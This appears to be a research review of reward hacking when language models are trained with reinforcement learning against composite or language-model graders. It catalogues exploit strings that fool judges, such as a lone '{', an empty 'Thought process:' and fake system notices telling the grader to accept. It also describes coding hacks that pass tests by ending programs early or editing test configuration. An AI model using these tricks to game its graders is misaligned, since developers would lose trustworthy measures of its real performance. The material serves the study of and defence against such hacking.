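# Does a policy trained against a composite grader exploit its weakest module?

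## Composite graders and what it means to exploit the weakest part

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader gives that output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For some tasks the grader can be exact, as when a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution. For many others no single program is enough, so developers combine several parts, called modules, into a composite grader. For example, *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) averages four scores to grade an image generator's output. Two come from learned models of image quality. The third comes from an optical character recognition (OCR) program that compares the lettering in the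 picture with the requested text, and the fourth comes from an object detector that checks the kinds, counts and relations of the objects shown.

Every module in a composite grader makes mistakes, and a natural guess is that a policy will mainly exploit the module that makes the most. This would be a case of reward hacking, in which the trained reward rises while the true objective, what the developers want, stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition for composite graders, under which a combined reward exhibits hacking if, for every policy that maximises it, some other policy earns less combined reward but does better on the true objective.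 The paper treats hacking as a property of the combination, so a composite grader can go wrong even when nobody can identify a faulty module.

### How training turns rewards into behaviour

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used training algorithm for language models. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs from the current policy, 64 per question in the original work, and the grader scores all of them. Each output then receives an advantage:

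advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an output more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose a grader gives each of eight outputs a reward of 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it. If it accepts one output, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted output gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If it accepts four, the accepted outputs get +1 and the rejected ones get −1. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, no matter how many outputs were wrong (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

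Dividing by the standard deviation gives a small reward the same effect as a large one when it is the only difference within the group. Suppose seven outputs score 0 and the eighth scores 0.1 because it satisfied a minor module of the composite grader. The eighth output's advantage is again about 2.65.

Many training objectives also contain a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point, and the objective becomes expected reward minus β times that divergence. Under the best policy for this objective, each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(reward/β). *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to predict the results of training. If the reference model produces a worthless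 output 1% of the time, and that output earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, the best policy produces it 2.7% of the time with β at 1 and 60% of the time with β at 0.2. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts towards a flaw in the grader, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exploit that flaw.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) leaves out the penalty, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) leaves it out by default. The second paper studies language models graded against checklists, many of them medical. In its medical experiments, raising the penalty restored the appropriateness of the policy's advice only once the policy had stopped learning.

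### Rules for combining verdicts

An aggregation rule turns the modules' verdicts into one reward. The common rules can disagree sharply about the same output.

| Aggregation rule | What it pays | Reward for module scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | each score times a fixed weight, added up | 0.73, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Average | the same, with equal weights | 0.63 |
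| Minimum | the lowest score | 0.2 |
| All must pass | 1 if every score clears a threshold, otherwise 0 | 0, with a threshold of 0.5 |
| Any may pass | 1 if at least one score clears the threshold | 1, with the same threshold |

Under a weighted sum, success on one module makes up for failure on another. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe the sum as a projection that loses information. With equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer and a well-formatted wrong one earn the same total, so GRPO cannot distinguish them. In one of their mathematics runs, which summed rewards for accuracy, format and length, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

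Requiring several criteria to hold together changes how much reward a policy gains by improving each one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* works this out for checklists. Under a weighted sum, each criterion that holds adds a fixed amount of reward, so a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can add the same amount. If the criteria instead form a group that gives reward only when all of them hold, and they succeed independently, the marginal gain from improving one criterion is the group's weight multiplied by the probability that all the others hold. Improving an easy criterion therefore adds little reward while a harder one in the group usually fails. In a group of three, if the other two hold with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the marginal gain from improving the third is 9% of the group's weight. If both hold with probability 0.9, it is 81%.

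Working systems often combine several aggregation rules. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) adds together a learned preference score, a checklist for requested content and a checklist for unwanted content. A gate turns on the last of these only for prompts that call for strict adherence. Separate detectors look for known exploits, and any detector that fires cancels any positive preference reward. An output earns nothing for passing the detectors, which keeps them from becoming targets themselves. *Mage-Flow* (2026) instead tags each training prompt to send the image model's output to exactly one evaluator, so no scores are combined within a prompt and no other module checks the output.

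### Specialist and redundant modules

The effect of an aggregation rule depends on whether the modules check the same thing. Specialist modules each check a different property, so only one module covers each property. Redundant modules check the same property, so a wrong output must get past all of them if the rule requires every module to pass. One grader can use both arrangements. *X-Omni* (2025) combines a preference score, a vision-language judge and a text-accuracy score, and uses two different OCR engines together to produce the text-accuracy score.

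Suppose a policy draws shop signs and a grader with three modules checks them. A module's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs of a given kind that it accepts. In this example, the three rates are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30.

Suppose first that the modules are specialists and a picture must pass all of them. The first checks that the picture contains a sign, the second checks the lettering, and the third checks whether the style matches the request. If a picture has a proper sign and correct lettering but the wrong style, the first two modules will pass it (assuming they never reject correct work). However low their error rates are, the picture is accepted whenever the third module misses the fault, which happens 30% of the time.

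If all three modules check the lettering and their errors are independent, a misspelled sign gets through only when all three miss it, which happens with probability 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0003, or 0.03%. Halving any one module's error rate halves this probability, so improving the worst module helps no more than improving another by the same factor. The result depends heavily on independence. If the misspelled signs that get past the first module also get past the other two, the rate is 2%, nearly seventy times higher.

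If a single acceptance is enough, the same misspelled sign fails only when all three modules reject it. It passes with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 35%. The worst module has the largest effect on this total. Cutting its false-acceptance rate from 0.30 to 0.05 would lower the total to about 12%, while halving the best module's rate would barely change it.

If a grader averages the scores of three specialist modules, a picture in the wrong style still earns two thirds of the full reward when the third module catches the fault. A faulty picture can therefore earn most of the reward without any module making a mistake.

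### Accuracy on ordinary outputs

The shop-sign arithmetic used assumed false-positive rates. Developers estimate a module's reliability by averaging over a test set of ordinary outputs. If one kind of output appears once in 10,000 test items and the module always wrongly accepts it, the error lowers the module's measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. But if training leads the policy to produce only that kind of output, the module will always be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good prediction on the original distribution of outputs does not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy generates.

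A policy can search for a grader's errors without intending to. GRPO samples many outputs and reinforces those that score above their group's average, which amounts to a search over thousands of updates. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding an example by accident while training a policy with a large language model as the judge. Such judges often agree with people more than 80% of the time. During the run, the policy collapsed into answers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" with nothing after it, and the judge kept rewarding them. On one set of questions from many subjects, the same judge accepted the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer 67% of the time. A test set built from sincere attempts would contain almost no answers like these.

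The robot experiments of Luo and colleagues show the problem with more ordinary outputs. Robometer, a learned reward model, scored a robot arm's attempts to open the middle one of several drawers. Its overall AUROC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, was 0.850, where 0.5 is chance. For failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer, the AUROC was only 0.539. The overall figure is much higher because it is a weighted average over kinds of failure, and wrong-drawer attempts made up only about one failure in six. Most of the rest were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to score low.

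Training then amplified the failure that the average had hidden. Wrong-drawer attempts rose from 14% to 25% of the total. Their mean reward was 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but well above the mean of 0.32 over all attempts. Under mild optimisation, an outcome becomes more common when it scores above the outcomes it can replace, so wrong-drawer attempts could increase without outscoring successes. Success also rose by 10.2 percentage points, so a developer watching the success rate would not have noticed the problem. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer attempts roughly unchanged.

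Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Free Checker*, a survey of graders for robots, that a score used to rank finished candidates needs good average accuracy, because its errors tend to average out. If the score is instead used as a training reward, it needs to have "no exploitable region", since one rare region of wrong scores can be enough to spoil it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training. Accuracy falls short partly because it counts every error alike, while *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless to training or even help it. Measures that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

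### Four readings of "weakest"

If test accuracy is an unreliable guide, "the weakest module" needs a more careful definition, and the phrase has at least four plausible readings. In many graders, one module fits several of these readings at once, so a training run against such a grader cannot distinguish between them. Experiments are more informative when the readings identify different modules as the weakest.

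In the simple version of the claim, the weakest module is the one with the highest error rate before training, and the policy exploits that module. Seeing this repeatedly across different graders would support the claim, particularly if fixing the least accurate module shifted the exploitation to the next least accurate. It would count against the claim if the policy exploited an accurate module and left a less accurate one alone.

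**Most often reached.** A flaw can earn the policy reward only if the policy's outputs trigger it. Suppose the shop-sign policy misspells one sign in five but gets the style wrong once in a thousand pictures. Misspellings will then earn undeserved rewards far more often, even though the text reader's false-positive rate is 0.05 and the style judge's is 0.30. Lyu and colleagues use "exposure" for the product of how often the policy makes an error and how often the grader misses it. In their runs, the more accurate of two related judges was exploited more often. A good test is to keep the grader fixed and change the starting policy. If the exploited flaw also changes, how often the policy reaches a flaw matters more than the module's accuracy.

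**Most influential in the total.** Here the pressure gathers on whichever module moves the combined reward most, whether through its weight, the spread of its scores or the ease of satisfying it. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified GRPO with two modules, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. One behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward. The other aims at the primary reward and sometimes misses. Let η be the chance that a response satisfies both modules at once, and ρ the chance that an attempt at the primary task otherwise succeeds. Under any rule that treats the modules alike and pays for a single success, the auxiliary behaviour leads in expected reward by

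(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (reward for one success − reward for none)

The lead is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1, and training converges on the auxiliary behaviour from any starting point.

Their experiments support this with modules that make almost no errors. One compared the final answer with a stored solution, and the other checked whether the response was under 200 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on correctness alone solved 63.4% of held-out problems within four tries. Trained on the average of the two rewards, it solved 22.0%, with responses nine tokens long. The lowest-accuracy reading does not cover this case. Cutting the weight on brevity to 0.1 did not help (21.3%). This fits the side effect of GRPO's division, because on a hard prompt where no response is correct, brevity is the only difference left in the group. The minimum rule, which lies outside the theorem,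 did not help either (21.9%). Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised the figure to 58.1%. This is the kind of evidence this reading needs, because only the way of combining the modules changed.

All the modules may share a weakness, in which case the policy may settle on a defect that none of them penalises. For example, an image can show a shop sign with the right lettering, objects and style above a door with no handle, and modules that check only those three properties will not penalise the missing handle. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a medical example. Editing answers to recommend an unwarranted high-risk test changed the checklist reward by 0.3 points, less than paraphrasing did, because no criterion forbade such a test.

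An exploit would be evidence of a shared blind spot if it survived the repair or replacement of any single module and showed up only on an outside measure. That measure could be a person's assessment or a held-out judge, which is a grader that developers use for measurement but never for training. It must also be unlikely to share the training grader's blind spots. In the same medical experiments, a judge from the training grader's model family measured a smaller loss of quality than a judge from a different family did.

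## A judge with fourteen known flaws: which one the policy finds first

A flaw's exposure is its false-positive rate multiplied by the policy's propensity, which is how often the policy produces that kind of output before training. Suppose the shop-sign policy leaves the sign out of 10% of its pictures and gets the style wrong in 0.1%. The sign module accepts 2% of the pictures that lack a sign, and the style module accepts 30% of those in the wrong style. Out of 1,000 pictures, the sign module wrongly accepts 2 on average (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.02), and the style module wrongly accepts 0.3 (1,000 × 0.001 × 0.30). The more reliable module gives out almost seven times as many undeserved rewards. The style module would give out as many if about 0.67% of pictures had the wrong style.

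Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which flaw a policy exploits first. Their grader was a single language-model judge with up to 14 known flaws, rather than a set of modules. The test was clean because they could change the propensity of each flaw without changing the judge.

### Setting propensity by hand

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on math problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a stored solution, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate rule-based checker recorded which answers were really correct.

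The 14 flaws are patterns of worthless answers that some judges mark as correct, such as a lone "{", a thousand random characters, the word "True", a fake system notice telling the grader to accept, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Thirteen come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which studied judges as a second check on answers that an exact rule had rejected. Lyu and colleagues chose one string for each pattern and measured how often each of seven judges accepted it across 471 problems. xVerify accepted no string on more than 0.4% of the problems, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the largest of the seven, accepted "{" on 84.7% and almost never accepted the other strings.

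Left alone, the policy hardly ever wrote such answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the patterns. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it briefly on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the worthless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the doses rotated across three versions of the policy in a Latin square, so that every pattern received every dose once. Three of the 14 show the scheme:

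| String | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| "Thought process:" | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| A claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Next the researchers sampled 4,000 responses from each fine-tuned policy on each of two sets of problems, one hard and one easy, to measure the propensities. Each GRPO step used eight responses to each of 32 problems, 256 in all, so they expressed exposure as

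exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

This is the number of undeserved rewards that a pattern should earn per step at the start of training. They tested the policy every ten steps during training and counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points at two tests in a row.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, the two sets of problems and the three versions of the policy. Nine tested three other judges on the hard problems, and three control runs used a policy fine-tuned without any of the strings.

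### Exposure against the false-positive rate

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs it had neither.

| Measured before training | Runs in which the top-ranked pattern was exploited first | AUROC |
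|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy | cannot rank patterns within a run | 0.379 |

The AUROC measures how reliably each score ranks exploited patterns above the others in the 24 runs with the first four judges. By this measure, the false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure. But many of the comparisons are easy, because a policy gains nothing from strings that the judge almost never accepts, and the false-positive rate alone rules those out. The false-positive rate fails on strings that the judge often accepts but the policy rarely writes. One example is "{", which made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples in the second version of the policy.

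Judge accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance. Lyu and colleagues assumed that less accurate judges were at greater risk, and the AUROC of 0.379 means that this assumption was wrong more often than not. With only four judges, that figure means little, and a direct comparison between two of them is more informative. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into R1-Distill-Verifier raised its accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 0.933 to 0.979, but it also raised the share of audit problems on which the judge accepted "{" from 13% to 63%, and "Thought process:" from 37% to 61%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

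The 12 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the runs started from only three fine-tuned policies. The worthless strings also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than accidental contamination would probably produce. Six further runs addressed both problems. Each started from its own policy, fine-tuned with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. That is closer to the 1% of hacking examples that *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found was enough for the behaviour to return in later reinforcement learning.

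The researchers chose each pair of patterns so that propensity and the false-positive rate favored different ones, and recorded their predictions before training. In one run, 2.13% of the policy's responses claimed that its algorithms had confirmed the answer, and 0.59% gave a sham explanation. The judge accepted the claim 61% of the time and the explanation 90% of the time. Exposure was 3.33 for the claim and 1.35 for the explanation, and the policy exploited the claim first. In another run, the sham explanation competed with a fake system notice. The policy wrote the notice more often (1.87% against 1.40%), but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, and the policy exploited the explanation first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs, while the false-positive rate alone was wrong in four and propensity alone in the other two.

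The effect of dose was less certain. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, policies had 112 opportunities to exploit a pattern at each dose. They did so zero times at the lowest dose, twice at the middle dose and seven times at the highest. A test of this trend gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. All nine cases involved the same four patterns, which limits how strong the test could be.

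### How long exploitation takes

If exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of undeserved rewards, doubling the exposure should halve the wait. The first events in the 12 runs fit this closely. Lyu and colleagues estimated

log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

with natural logarithms, which is close to 281 divided by the exposure. A pattern with an exposure of 2 should take off at about step 138, and one with an exposure of 4 at about step 68. The number of rewards needed was fixed only loosely, since the exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 before they took off. The predictions had wide margins too. For the run with an exposure of 3.33, the central prediction was step 82 and the 90% window ran from step 44 to step 153. The event came at step 60. All six of the two-pattern runs fell inside their windows, but all six were earlier than the central prediction.

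The formula also suggests why the untouched policy seemed safe. Even with a judge that accepted every worthless string, its exposure would have been below 0.03, which corresponds to more than 10,000 steps. That figure lies far outside the data, but *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) supports the general point, since a low starting rate delayed the exploit there but did not prevent it. Prime Intellect, a company that runs training for other developers, trained a one-billion-parameter model to write about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word. Every use of the word earned the reward, so only propensity varied. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of responses at first and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100.

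The wait in those runs was not inversely proportional to exposure, though. "Forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight" at the start but took 11 steps, whereas an inverse relationship would give fewer than four. This is probably because growth compounds. Each reward makes the word more common, which brings more rewards, and under steady compounding the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting rate. The order of the words matched their starting rates in both kinds of growth, so a ranking by exposure is probably more reliable than a predicted time.

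Comparing different training runs is harder still. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which models could earn full reward on programming problems by writing their own lenient tests or by memorising the examples in the prompt. It defined onset as the first step at which half of the responses were hacks. Some policies that hacked more often before training reached onset later than policies that had hacked less. Onset for the same starting policy could also vary widely with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses sampled per problem. Sampling more responses per problem could make onset earlier, as would be expected if exposure matters, because the policy has more chances to find a rare hack.

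Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks how rewards on one problem change behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model, then used it to predict the median onset for a larger one under eight training set-ups. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. Exposure alone doesn't account for these effects between problems. Exposure worked well in the mathematics runs partly because the patterns compared were competing in the same run, under the same settings.

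### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 runs in which the policy exploited a flaw used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, exploitation never developed, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. Lyu and colleagues had 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a flaw only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened. The judges were no more lenient on hard problems. Early in training, they accepted 14.7% of the worthless strings on both sets.

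GRPO's advantage explains much of the difference. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, giving each accepted response a reward of 1 and the others 0. The group mean is q, so an accepted response lies 1 − q above it. The standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)) if the calculation divides by the number of responses. If it divides by one fewer, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample, the result is larger by a factor of √(8/7), a correction that *SPPO* (2026) also includes. The advantage of an accepted response is then

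(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

With q at 0.2, a typical value for the hard problems, this is about 1.87. With q at 0.64, typical of the easy ones, it is about 0.70. An accepted exploit on a hard problem therefore gets more than two and a half times the advantage. (With the same correction, the single accepted response out of eight in the first section would get 2.47 instead of 2.65.)

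On a hard problem, where the judge accepts few responses, an exploit can make up a larger share of what the update reinforces. If the judge accepts two responses and one is a lone "{", that string makes up half of what is reinforced. If it accepts five, the string makes up a fifth, and the other four may be correct solutions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update from a group of responses equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average accepted and the average rejected response, with each response represented by the direction that would make it more likely. The standard deviation is greatest when half the responses are accepted, so hard problems don't produce larger updates overall.

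*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions too much weight, and leaves the division out. Developers can do the same with a setting described in *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for the library that the mathematics runs used. Omitting the division would narrow the gap between hard and easy problems but not close it. The advantage of an accepted response would be 1 − q, which is 0.77 to 0.81 on the hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on the easy ones.

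Rejected exploits matter as well. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is

f × (1 − q)/s − (1 − f) × q/s = (f − q)/s

where s is the group's standard deviation. Training therefore reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. A string that passes 61% of the time has an average advantage of about 0.96 when q is 0.2 and about −0.06 when q is 0.64. The same flaw gains ground on hard problems and slowly loses it on easy ones, where honest work pays slightly better. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by propensity to get a second score. It ranked the first-exploited pattern top as often as exposure did in the main runs and raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because it gave lower scores to the patterns that stayed flat on easy problems.

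One weakness in the comparison is that the hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions. The difference in advantage held within one collection, but no training run used problems from that collection alone. But the coding runs support the same conclusion. When Deng and colleagues put the easiest problems first, hacking became dominant earlier than under many other orderings. They suggest that this ordering grouped the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions were available to compete with hacks the policy had already found.

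A composite grader can complicate this pattern. In a second set of experiments by Prime Intellect, very easy tasks were almost as vulnerable as very hard ones. Prime Intellect added the hidden reward for a word, this time "silver", to a visible score for following written instructions. When a response had to satisfy every instruction to earn the visible score, almost none did, and "silver" appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps. When the score required only the easiest instruction, nearly every response earned it from the start, and the word took 47 steps to become as common. It took 77 steps when the visible score was an average over seven instructions and the model could keep improving.

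The difference comes from how the rewards combine. In the mathematics runs, a correct answer and a worthless string could earn the same single reward. If the judge accepted all eight responses, every advantage was zero and training could not reinforce an exploit. In a weighted sum, the reward for "silver" still differed between responses after the visible score no longer did, as the brevity reward in the first section did when no answer was correct. A flaw in one module of a weighted sum is therefore most dangerous when the other modules give every response about the same score, whether high or low.

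### Blocking one flaw

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked from the start, as a designer might do by adding a rule against a known exploit. The policies exploited another flaw in all four. The researchers had chosen runs in which, with that pattern blocked, exposure and the false-positive rate pointed to different patterns.

In two of the runs they blocked the string that the judge accepted most often. The policy had exploited a different pattern in the original run, and it still exploited that one first. A developer who ranked flaws by false-positive rate would have repaired the wrong one. In the other two runs they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy then exploited another pattern, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

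Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the remaining run, the fake system notice ranked first by exposure. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the notice had almost no advantage and the policy's use of it stayed flat. Instead, the policy exploited the claim about advanced algorithms, which ranked third by exposure and second by the score based on average advantage.

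Exploitation also shifts to the remaining flaws when developers block others partway through training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests it could cheat by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program before the tests could fail, or altering the tests' configuration. When about 40% of the model's answers were hacks, they made copies of it and blocked two of the three methods in each copy. Sixty steps later, the remaining method accounted for 85% to 91% of the hacks in each copy and appeared in 49% to 61% of all answers.

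In another copy, they replaced the faulty tests with a complete set. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% of answers within 20 steps, and then to 3%. When they brought the faulty tests back after 80 steps, hacking returned to a sustained 25% in 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps the original model had needed to reach that level.

An added rule can speed up an exploit. Prime Intellect tried forbidding words that contain the letter "v", including "silver". Because many ordinary words contain a "v", the rule lowered the visible score that the model could reach. Once that score stopped improving, responses scored differently mainly because of the hidden reward, and the model started using "silver" more readily than it had without the rule.

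### Later takeovers

A policy does not always end with the pattern it exploits first. Propensity decided the first exploit in four of the two-pattern runs. In three of those four, the other pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The later pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, well below that of the pattern it replaced.

This follows from the average-advantage formula. Early on, a new pattern is compared with the policy's ordinary responses, and on hard problems the judge accepts only about a fifth of those. It accepts many flawed patterns more often than that, so the one that earns rewards fastest grows first. Once that pattern fills most of the group, the group's acceptance rate approaches the judge's acceptance rate for the pattern. If the policy now mostly writes the claim about advanced algorithms, which the judge accepts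 61% of the time, a sham explanation that passes 90% of the time is well above the group average and will grow if the policy still writes it.

In six of the 46 runs, a second exploit later replaced the first. In all six, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first, both in the audit before training and between the two takeovers. But a high false-positive rate was not enough to cause a takeover. In the fourth of those two-pattern runs, the policy had stopped writing sham explanations, so the judge had none to reward and the first exploit remained.

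The coding runs contain a similar case. In one setting that Deng and colleagues studied, a program earned full reward if it passed the few examples printed in the prompt. Among the programs that passed only those examples, flawed but genuine attempts at a solution were fairly common at the start and memorised answers much rarer, but memorised answers came to dominate training. A prediction based on the initial counts would have favoured the flawed attempts. Memorising passes the examples more reliably, however, and a policy can reuse it on any problem, while a particular mistake in an algorithm may help with only one.

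The false-positive rate still matters. A flaw that the judge accepts very often may have little effect at first because the policy rarely uses it, then become dominant hundreds of steps later. Exposure is the main concern for a developer who stops training early, but the flaws with the highest false-positive rates become more important in a long run, provided the policy still produces them occasionally.

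### From one judge to several modules

All the evidence for exposure in the mathematics runs comes from one small policy, 300 steps of training and 14 patterns that researchers already knew about. A larger policy might find other patterns. Fine-tuning also gave the policy habits it would otherwise almost never have had, so the experiments show what happens once a policy has such a habit, but not how it would develop one naturally.

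Very low natural propensities are hard to measure, since a sample of 4,000 responses will probably miss a pattern that appears once in 10,000. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates by starting a model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about three exploits per billion responses, but direct sampling found about three per 10,000. The method was poorly suited to finding most of the early exploits, which came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce a cheating program. The trend in the estimates did identify which exploits would later become common, but this was an easy task that mostly involved distinguishing between a model fine-tuned on exploits and models that were not.

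The largest gap between this setup and a composite grader is that one judge handled all 14 patterns and gave one verdict on each response. If a composite grader requires every module to pass, the natural counterpart of the judge's false-positive rate is the probability that all the modules accept the same faulty output. If the grader uses a weighted sum, the relevant test is whether a faulty output's average total reward exceeds that of the other outputs in its group.

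## A verifier degraded one stage at a time

The strings in the mathematics runs were worthless by design, but many real outputs are partly right, and a grader can overrate them. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this error. They built an exact verifier (a grader that checks outputs against a known standard), made versions of it with one stage degraded, and trained a policy against each version. The exact verifier scored every output in the background, so they could measure how much harm each error did.

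### Scoring the reasons for a decision

The policy's task was to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, such as an intern's attempt to email personal data to a public website. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, the login level and the number of earlier violations. Only 124,416 combinations are possible, so a program can try them all and find every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does if any one of the set is removed.

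The verifier first extracts the features that an explanation cites. Precision is the share of those features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The true reward combines the two:

true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Explanations that are too long or give the wrong decision lose some of this reward. Each degraded verifier changes one stage of the calculation:

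| Verifier | What changes |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only | It checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons |
| Sufficiency | It checks whether the cited features settle the decision, even if some are irrelevant |
| Recall-only | It checks recall and ignores precision |
| Extraction noise | It flips each feature between cited and uncited with probability 5%, 15% or 30% |
| Coarse categories | It treats related features, such as three flags describing the data, as the same |
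| Outdated rules | It works out the reasons from rules with one rule missing |
| Language-model judge | A language model extracts the cited features |

### Selection error and the signed gap

Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error and signed gap. Selection error is the probability that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two outputs, with ties counting as half an error. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. A verifier is optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

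Suppose three explanations have true rewards of 1.0, 0.55 and 0.2, and a verifier scores them 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, which counts as half an error, so its selection error is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Its signed gap is about +0.22. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so selection error is closer than gap size to what training uses. A verifier that scored every explanation 0.3 too low would have a large gap but no selection error, and training would proceed as if its scores were exact.

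The researchers tested the verifiers on explanations they had written for 60 requests. Some explanations gave exactly the right reasons, while others were incomplete, padded with every feature or wrong about the decision. The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error, 0.504, because a good explanation and a bad one usually state the same decision and so get the same score. The verifier with the heaviest noise came next at 0.308, followed by the sufficiency verifier at 0.208.

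The sufficiency verifier does not penalize irrelevant features. Late in training, one explanation for blocking a request cited eight features: the user's role, missing login, access scope, email tool, personal data, credentials, public destination and earlier violations. Only three were relevant. The verifier held the cited features fixed and varied the other two. The decision never changed, so the explanation scored 1.00. The exact verifier gave it a precision of 3/8, or 0.375, and a recall of 1, for a true reward of 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55. Citing only the three relevant features would have earned 1.00 from both verifiers.

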